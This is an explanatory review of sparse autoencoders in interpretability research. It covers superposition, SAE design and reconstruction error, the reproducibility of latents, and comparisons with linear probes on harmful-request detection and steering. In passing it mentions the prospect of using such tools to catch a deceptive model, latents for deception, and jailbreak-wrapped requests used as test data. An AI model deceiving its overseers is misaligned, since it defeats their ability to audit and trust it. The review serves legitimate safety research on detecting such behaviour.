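# Sparse autoencoders in interpretability: the objections from unexplained error and weak practical results

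## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what was it hoped to show?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of components that people can try to name. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by studying their internal parts. Two papers from the AI company Anthropic, one in October 2023 on a tiny model and one in May 2024 on a commercial one, made the SAE the field's leading tool. Critics soon pointed out that the components leave part of the model's activity unexplained, and that simpler methods often do better on practical tasks. How serious each objection is depends on what people wanted from SAEs, which varied.

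### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation. In some layers, each number in the vector is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. The obvious way to interpret the model would be to record what makes each neuron fire.

Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time works badly, because most neurons seem to be "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the first of the two Anthropic papers, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

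*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had already offered a possible explanation. It starts from the idea that a model represents a concept or variable, called a feature, as a direction in the space of activations. If an activation had only three numbers, you could picture it as an arrow in a room. Each feature would be a direction, its strength would be a length along that direction, and the features present would add up to the arrow. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

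A feature's direction need not correspond to a single neuron. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is also how the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition. A space of *n* dimensions holds at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, so some features have to overlap. However, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. When features overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. If most features are absent most of the time, overlapping features are rarely active together, and this interference stays low.

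Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far this carried over to real networks, and the hypothesis was later challenged. But if it holds for language models, we should expect polysemantic neurons, and the task is to find the directions that represent features.

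### From an activation to a short list and back

Finding these features means recovering their many strengths from a smaller set of numbers. This can be possible if the strengths are sparse, meaning that only a few of them differ from zero. Exact recovery is computationally very hard, and an SAE approximates it with far less computation. Bricken and colleagues counted the SAE's limited power as a merit, because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot access.

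Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the general design in two lines, where *x* is the activation and *x̂* the rebuilt version:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset from the activation, multiplies by a matrix and adds another offset, which gives one number for each entry in the dictionary. The dictionary has far more entries than the activation has numbers. The function σ, confusingly called the "activation function", then sets most of the entries' numbers to zero. A dictionary entry, together with its number, is called a latent. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction, a column of *W_dec*. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active (nonzero) latent by that latent's number and adds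 up the results.

Training adjusts all of these weights to make one quantity small:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + S(f)$$

The difference *x* − *x̂* is the reconstruction error, and the first term is its squared length. The second term, *S*, penalises latent activity. Without it, the SAE could use so many latents that the list would be too long to read.

Versions of the SAE differ mainly in σ and *S*. Anthropic's SAE used a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths (an "L1" penalty). A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Its penalty is proportional to the number of active latents, regardless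 of their strength.

The calculation below applies TopK with *k* = 2 to the activation (2.2, 1.6, 0.3), using a dictionary of four latents and offsets of zero.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Encoder output | After TopK | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.72 | 0 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) |

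The decoder adds 1.0 × (1, 0, 0) and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gets (2.2, 1.6, 0). The reconstruction error is (0, 0, 0.3). Its squared length is 0.09, a little over 1% of the activation's 7.49. Latent 3 would have supplied exactly the missing part, but the list could hold only two latents.

An L1 penalty has a different side effect called shrinkage, which is a systematic underestimate of how strongly latents are active. If the penalty is 0.2 per unit of strength, for example, latent 3 comes back, but at 0.2 instead of 0.3, because the sum of the error and the penalty is smallest there. JumpReLU was designed partly to avoid shrinkage.

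Two numbers summarise how an SAE performs over a large body of text. L0 is the average number of latents active per token; in the example it is 2. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the total squared error divided by the total squared spread of the activations around their mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. For a given dictionary, lowering L0 generally raises FVU.

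SAEs can be compared with a much simpler method, the linear probe. To build one, researchers collect a model's activations on texts that have a certain property, such as requesting something harmful, and on texts that lack it. They label the activations and fit a single direction and a cut-off that separate the two groups. The probe detects only that property. An SAE is trained without labels and yields thousands or millions of directions, and people have to work out afterwards what each one stands for, if anything.

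### Anthropic's two demonstrations

Bricken and colleagues chose about the simplest language model that nobody could yet explain, a network with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096. (Both Anthropic papers call the latents themselves "features", which blurs a distinction that became important later.)

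To test whether the latents were meaningful, one of the authors scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the full range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem to have a clear meaning if you see only the texts that activate them most. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The gap is very large, but it rests on one rater and 162 latents and neurons. The team then had its language model, Claude, write an explanation of each latent and neuron and use it to predict where that latent or neuron would fire in new text. These predictions were also more accurate for latents than for neurons.

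One latent fired on Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the data, but it accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Among the tokens that activated it most weakly, the share was only 25%. The neuron whose activity most closely matched the latent's fired on a mixture of other non-English languages, so a search through the neurons would have missed it. Since an SAE trains only on activations, its latents could in principle reflect patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. To test this, researchers held latents at high values while the model generated text, and the output changed to match the latents' labels.

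In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether these results would hold in a model people actually used. They trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so the FVU was at most 0.35. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million in use.

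Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, graded about a thousand activating texts for each of four latents with straightforward meanings, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly fits). The labels fitted strongly activating texts well and weakly activating ones less well. These four latents had been picked for their clarity, so a separate comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons is better evidence about typical latents. In that comparison, the latents were clearly easier to interpret.

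The paper became famous for its steering experiments. The team found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which fired on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When they clamped this latent to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for code errors made the model report an error in a correct program, and clamping it far below zero made the model predict the output of a faulty program as if the fault were not there. These effects are causal and fit the latents' labels. But the latents were set well outside their normal range, so the experiments are better evidence of what a direction can do to the output than of what it does in ordinary use.

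Templeton and colleagues also asked whether linear probes would have worked as well. In a few case studies, they built probe directions from the same handful of examples they had used to find a latent. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. They concluded only that latents may work better than probes when there are very few examples, and they left open whether this matters in practice.

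"Scaling Monosemanticity" was equally open about other limits. There was no ground truth to score an SAE against, so the researchers used reconstruction and sparsity as stand-ins for interpretability. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, yet they found latents for only about 60% of them. The concepts without latents were usually rare ones. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working latents to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought they might be orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding the rest with existing methods would take more computing power than training the model had. They also found latents related to safety, including ones for deception, security flaws and biological weapons, but wrote that nothing in the paper showed any of them to be useful for safety work.

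### Three hopes

In a 2025 exchange with Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind listed what people had first hoped to get from SAEs: a complete decomposition of the model's activity, crisp representations of concepts, and "unknown unknowns", things nobody had thought to look for. People often treated these as a single goal, but it is possible to achieve some without the others.

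A decomposition can rebuild every activation perfectly without being useful. The three axes of the toy example do this, and so would a dictionary made of the neurons themselves, polysemantic or not. A dictionary with crisp latents can also have large gaps. For example, the one with the Golden Gate Bridge latent has no latents for two in five London boroughs. A crisp latent should fire only when its concept is present, which both Anthropic teams measured, and *whenever* its concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found much harder to test. It is also not obvious which concepts are the right ones. The smallest of Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

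Discovery requires much less. In the 2023 model, Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One fired mostly on letters and one on digits. The third made no sense until they noticed that it fired on strings that decoded into ordinary text, a pattern nobody would have trained a probe for. The hope of finding such things predates both Anthropic papers. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 prompt for research proposals, Chris Olah separated known safety problems from unknown ones and wanted auditors to be able to catch the unknown ones.

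The most ambitious safety plan built on SAEs was to list every feature in a model and check whether each one is safe. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces this plan to the toy-models paper and to Olah's informal note *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Marks, who calls the plan "enumerative safety", came to think it was why many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs.

This plan needs completeness, because a dangerous feature could otherwise sit in the part of the activity that the list leaves out. It also needs crispness, because the inspector could otherwise approve a latent whose label covers only some of what it does. A full and accurate list would also serve discovery, since it would include any surprising features. A partial list with imprecise labels can still reveal many surprises, but an inspector can't use it to rule out dangerous features.

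Even a complete list of clearly defined features might not reveal a danger that comes from a combination of them, because each feature could look harmless on its own. Templeton and colleagues note that a model can represent New York City without a feature for it, by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State.

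## What do the features leave out?

The SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained. If a larger dictionary could explain the rest, this would only be a question of cost. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found signs that it could not. Their team at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4 and fitted a formula that predicts the error from the number of latents *n* and the number active per token *k*. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives it in this form:

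$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on *n*, so it acts as a floor. Including it made the formula fit substantially better, although at first the OpenAI team saw no clear reason for a floor. With their fitted constants and 128 active latents, the floor is about 18% of the variance, and a dictionary of 16 million latents would miss about 5% more. Letting more latents be active lowers the floor only slowly, from about 20% with 32 active latents to 17% with 256.

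These figures are extrapolated from a single layer, and the formula holds only when *k* is small compared with the length of the activation. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain something other than sparse features, such as unstructured noise. If the model does not use that noise, the floor is harmless.

### How much does the error cost the model?

To find out, you can replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The usual score, "loss recovered", compares this drop in performance with the drop from replacing the activation with zeros. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2%.

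The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is, because wiping out the activation wrecks the model and almost anything looks good by comparison. In an invented example, a model's loss is 2, and it rises to 12 when the activation is set to zero and to 3 when the SAE is inserted. The SAE has recovered 90% of the loss, yet going from 2 to 3 can undo most of what the model learned in training. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one with the SAE inserted. For GPT-4, it was 10% of the compute used in its pretraining.

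Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, said in 2024 that this was the best such score he knew of, and that most SAEs probably kept between 1% and 10% of the model's effective training compute, or less. His estimate for other SAEs was partly guesswork, since most papers did not report enough for him to convert their results into effective compute. The best score was for one SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through the model requires SAEs at several layers, which could reduce performance further. Other researchers broadly agreed that the usual scores were misleading. One replied that SAEs might be useful anyway, and that practical tasks were a better test.

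I think both points are right, because they concern different uses. Someone who only reads the latents leaves the original activations in place, so the model's performance doesn't change. But replacing the activations with their reconstruction from the latents makes the model perform as if it had been trained with 90% less compute, so the latents are a poor candidate for a complete description of the activations.

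### Two parts of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the reconstruction error, which they call "dark matter". They used public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2, in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the start of each passage, where reconstruction is easier. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

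A single linear function of the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the squared length of the SAE's error. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Predicting the error vector, with its direction as well as its size, is harder. For each SAE, the researchers fitted a matrix *b* that turns an activation into a guess at its reconstruction error. They could then write the error as a sum:

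$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{b\,x}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - b\,x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance of the error, and for less in larger dictionaries. Its cosine similarity with the activation was around 0.5, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. A correction for shrinkage alone would have a cosine similarity of 1, so the linear part was not just a correction for shrinkage.

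In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided L0 was fixed. Suppose a small SAE misses 25% of the variance, split evenly between 12.5 points of linear error and 12.5 of nonlinear error. A larger SAE might miss only 20%, with the linear error down to 7.5 points and the nonlinear error still at 12.5. If this pattern continued, no dictionary could get the total error below 12.5%. In some other layers, the nonlinear part did shrink somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure.

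Engels and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the error into three sources: features the SAE has not learned yet, a dense component of the activation that no small set of features can capture, and errors the SAE introduces. They suggest that the linear error comes mostly from the first two sources and the nonlinear error mostly from the third. To test their method, they treated SAE outputs as real activations and added known amounts of noise, which the method estimated well. The method failed on sums of random vectors, even when they had added no noise, so it depends on how a model's features are arranged.

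If the unlearned features are in the linear error, a new SAE should learn more from it than from the nonlinear error. The researchers tested this on one SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. A new SAE trained on the linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and one trained on the nonlinear error left about 59%. Latents from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small, and since an SAE could explain about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, that error also contains a good deal of structure.

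The nonlinear error also makes the model's predictions worse. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

They then tried two ways to reduce the error. The first replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for a better combination of latents for each activation. This cut the total FVU by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents is not the main problem. The second used the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model, which predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer's own SAE output predicted 50%, but that is partly circular because nonlinear error is defined using that output.

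The activation minus a linear function of the activation is still linear, so anything nonlinear in the remainder must come from *x̂*, the SAE's output. A constant nonlinear error is therefore a fact about how these SAEs fail. It is good evidence that, in the middle layers of these models, making the same kind of SAE bigger at the same L0 leaves a large part of the error untouched. It doesn't prove that the model stores features in some nonlinear form, or rule out that a different kind of dictionary would do better.

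### Are the errors worse than random ones?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors were "pathological". He replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. If a random error of the same size does less damage, the SAE must be leaving out something the model particularly relies on.

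Whether the errors look unusually harmful depends on what counts as a random mistake. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the model is unlikely to make much use of a random direction. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel therefore compared the errors with shifts along the difference between two real activations, as did Lee and Heimersheim (2024) in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Against this baseline, the errors no longer looked unusually harmful. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this choice by confirming that GPT-2 reacts more strongly to a push towards a real activation than to a push in a random direction.

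So the word "pathological" was too strong, but the better baseline still implies that SAE errors do about as much damage as mistakes along directions that separate one real activation from another. The error floor therefore matters, because the errors are not harmless noise. In one later test, for instance, reconstructions lost information about whether a request had harmful intent.

### Would a good reconstruction be enough?

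Even without the error, we would still need to know whether the latents matched the model's features. We don't know the true features of real models, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations out of known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and the correct L0.

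When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, a variant that applies the limit on active features to a batch of tokens together, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

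The TopK result shows that the equal-frequency problem was solvable and that the other methods had missed the solution. But 71% is not a very good reconstruction, compared with the 85% of variance that the same team's SAEs explained in a real model. The toy space was also more crowded, with a fifth as many active features as dimensions. The experiment shows that a middling reconstruction can come from mostly wrong latents, but not how many latents are wrong in a real SAE.

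On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions that had either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights fixed at random values. They also tested a "soft-frozen" version, which let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 160 active latents.

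| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on concept detection. In the editing test, researchers swap latents to change one of the model's answers without changing related ones. For example, they try to make it place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE.

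Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is somewhat generous because they take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches the SAEs on all of them. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because it still has plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have about 0.02. However, tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68.

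Even with these discounts, the gaps are much smaller than you would expect if the tests measured whether an SAE had found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Others have found similar problems. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, SAEs often get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on a language model with random weights and on a trained one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and advised against using two of its metrics.

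### A case for real features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) gives a more hopeful account. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed dictionary, and that the activation always determines which features were used. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg proved that if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, this dictionary is essentially the only efficient one. Any other dictionary that rebuilds the activations exactly needs at least as many active features, and if it has fewer entries than the original, it must sometimes use at least twice as many active features.

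A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every feature. If such a dictionary has close to the lowest possible error and uses the right number of active latents, it recovers the most common features, and a larger one recovers more. A feature is certain to be recovered if it is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit.

This predicts, contrary to much earlier work, that latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one and that SAEs trained on different data should share latents. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in each of the five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, an older method for finding important directions,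 mostly gave no matches and never gave more than 15%.

The theory could also explain why latents split, like the San Francisco latent that became eleven in Anthropic's largest dictionary. A medium-sized dictionary may save space by merging a general feature with each of its special cases, and a large enough one should separate them again. Peng and colleagues saw this with a latent for words starting with "a", which got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The decline disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more latents at once, which suggests that too low an L0 was the main cause.

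The theorem is consistent with the 7 to 9% in the artificial data because it applies only to dictionaries that are close to the best possible. The SAEs there missed 29% of the variance even though a perfect solution existed, so they were far from the best possible. Training can fail to find the true features even when those features are unique.

The larger gap is between the theory and language models that generate text. Peng and colleagues tested two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They leave the activations inside text-generating models, where Gao and Engels found persistent errors, for future work. The theory also assumes that the features account for everything, so a dense component of the kind Engels and colleagues propose would contradict it.

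### Do the same latents come back?

If SAEs find features that really exist in the model, training one twice should give the same latents. The research group EleutherAI trained two TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 53% of the latents had a close counterpart in the other SAE, and the share fell as dictionaries got larger. Many of the latents without a counterpart were interpretable, which is another reason not to treat a clear label as proof that a latent matches a feature.

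Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far less data. Under a looser criterion, which only requires the encoder and the decoder to point to the same counterpart, 67% had a match even with 5 million tokens. But such counterparts can mean different things. One latent fired on medical words and its counterpart on mathematical expressions and code. Since the runs used different amounts of data, these percentages don't measure how well two full-sized runs would agree.

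Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which latents fail to reappear when only the random seed changes. The stable latents account for most of the reconstruction and predictive performance. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Groups of them still cover the same small region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise, but each run divides that region into latents differently.

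This fits with Peng and colleagues' finding that common features persist more often than rare ones. It also complicates the plan of listing every feature and checking whether each is safe, because a dangerous feature might well be rare. An inspector could approve every label among the rare features, retrain the SAE with a different seed, and get a different set of labels to check.

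## Do the features beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Another way to judge SAEs is to check whether they help with a downstream task, one that you can state and score without mentioning interpretability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with something easier, so they tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. The SAEs detected them less well than linear probes did, which was one reason the team made SAE research a lower priority.

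### Detecting harmful requests

The team hoped SAEs would beat linear probes in out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, where the test data differ in kind from the training data. They did not expect SAEs to win on familiar data, because a linear probe learns directly from labelled examples of the task. A linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it has many ways to pick up accidental patterns. If the harmful training examples were all long, for instance, it might partly learn to detect length. A classifier that uses only a few latents has fewer ways to do this. If those latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, the classifier should keep working when the style of the requests changes.

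The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The classifiers had to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused. To make this harder, the team disguised some requests by wrapping harmful ones in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying, and by placing harmful-sounding text inside harmless tasks. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples from other datasets with other disguises.

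The score was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and just over 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones.

The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. Classifiers with several latents could. They needed about 20 according to the post's summary, but according to its results section, five or more largely closed the gap to the linear probe. More importantly, both sections report that these classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on out-of-distribution data, while the linear probe hardly got worse, which is the opposite of what the team had predicted.

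The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection, and were trained on pretraining text rather than conversations, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and also continued training the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally but closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes can use every latent, so a limit on the number of latents cannot explain their failures. With the original SAEs, they scored only 0.0018 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on OOD data. This OOD gap means they ranked about one pair of requests in 20 the wrong way round, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. After chat training, the gap was still 0.039. The SAE had discarded information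 that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

Smith and colleagues suggest four explanations for the failure and suspect that several are true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely, or missed some. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, so limiting a classifier to a few latents would not make it more likely to pick the right ones. The loss from reconstruction suggests that missing information is at least part of the problem. Accidental patterns are a less likely cause, because the team had already removed the ones they could find.

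### Finding flaws in a dataset

When the team looked for SAE latents that separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones, one of the best was a latent for question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. All the harmful ones were instructions. The team doubted that they would have noticed this imbalance from linear probes alone. They corrected it before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the experiment somewhat understates how useful the SAEs were.

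*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports flaws in two public datasets that were found using sparse autoencoder latents. In a collection of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation revealed that the AI passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a well-known grammar dataset, a latent for ungrammatical text fired on many sentences that were labelled correct. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, the result differed from the label for 25% of them.

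The researchers also found both problems with an ordinary linear probe, by examining the text that activated it most and the labels it disagreed with. The SAE was therefore not the only way to find them, but it can still be easier to use. Public websites already list what many latents respond to, and an SAE can separate several unwanted patterns where a probe gives only one direction. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was also considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels.

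### A hundred other tasks

Harmful intent might be a bad task for SAEs, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations, picked the best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. Then they added SAE classifiers to the candidates and repeated the process. The difference between the two scores measures what a researcher would gain from also having SAEs available.

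With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because the classifier that does best on validation data is not always the best on test data. The researchers then made the training data scarce, with as few as two examples, or so unbalanced that one class made up only 5% of it. Adding SAEs did not help on average in either case. They also flipped up to half the training labels at random and compared an SAE classifier with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE classifier again had no advantage.

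On eight tasks with out-of-distribution test data, the SAE classifiers often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent, by contrast, fired in several languages. Removing latents that looked irrelevant improved the scores only a little, so the main problem was that correctly labelled latents fired on only some of the cases their labels described, rather than that the classifiers had picked the wrong latents.

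An earlier paper, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024), described preliminary work at Anthropic in which SAEs were slightly better than linear probes at detecting misuse of biology. The SAE classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered over many tokens. The linear probe likewise used the highest value of each component of the activation. This was a weak baseline, because those components are rarely interpretable on their own.

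Kantamneni and colleagues tried the method on 60 of their datasets. Taking the highest values raised the share of tasks on which SAEs did best from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when they added a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to focus on. Anthropic's dataset could still be one of the few on which SAEs do best, but nobody outside the company could check.

### Steering and unlearning

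SAEs first became famous for steering, so they might do better there. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this with 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each method had to bring a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

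$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. An answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0, so a method cannot do well by repeating the concept in broken sentences. The benchmark also measures how well each method detects concepts, using AUROC.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
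| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. It takes almost no work to compute, and it beat the SAEs on both tests. But linear probes were worse than SAEs at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may still be poor for making the model produce it.

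The concepts came from the automatic labels of the SAE's own latents, which should have favoured the SAE, but many of those labels were poor. Using labelled examples to choose each latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the detection gap came from the labels rather than a lack of suitable latents. Still, a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, scoring 0.914. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

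In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that SAE steering can work well if the latents are better labelled and selected. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to AxBench's result for LoRA but fell short of prompting. Latents that fired on posts with a given tag also tended to push the model's answers towards that topic, which is good evidence that the new labels fit.

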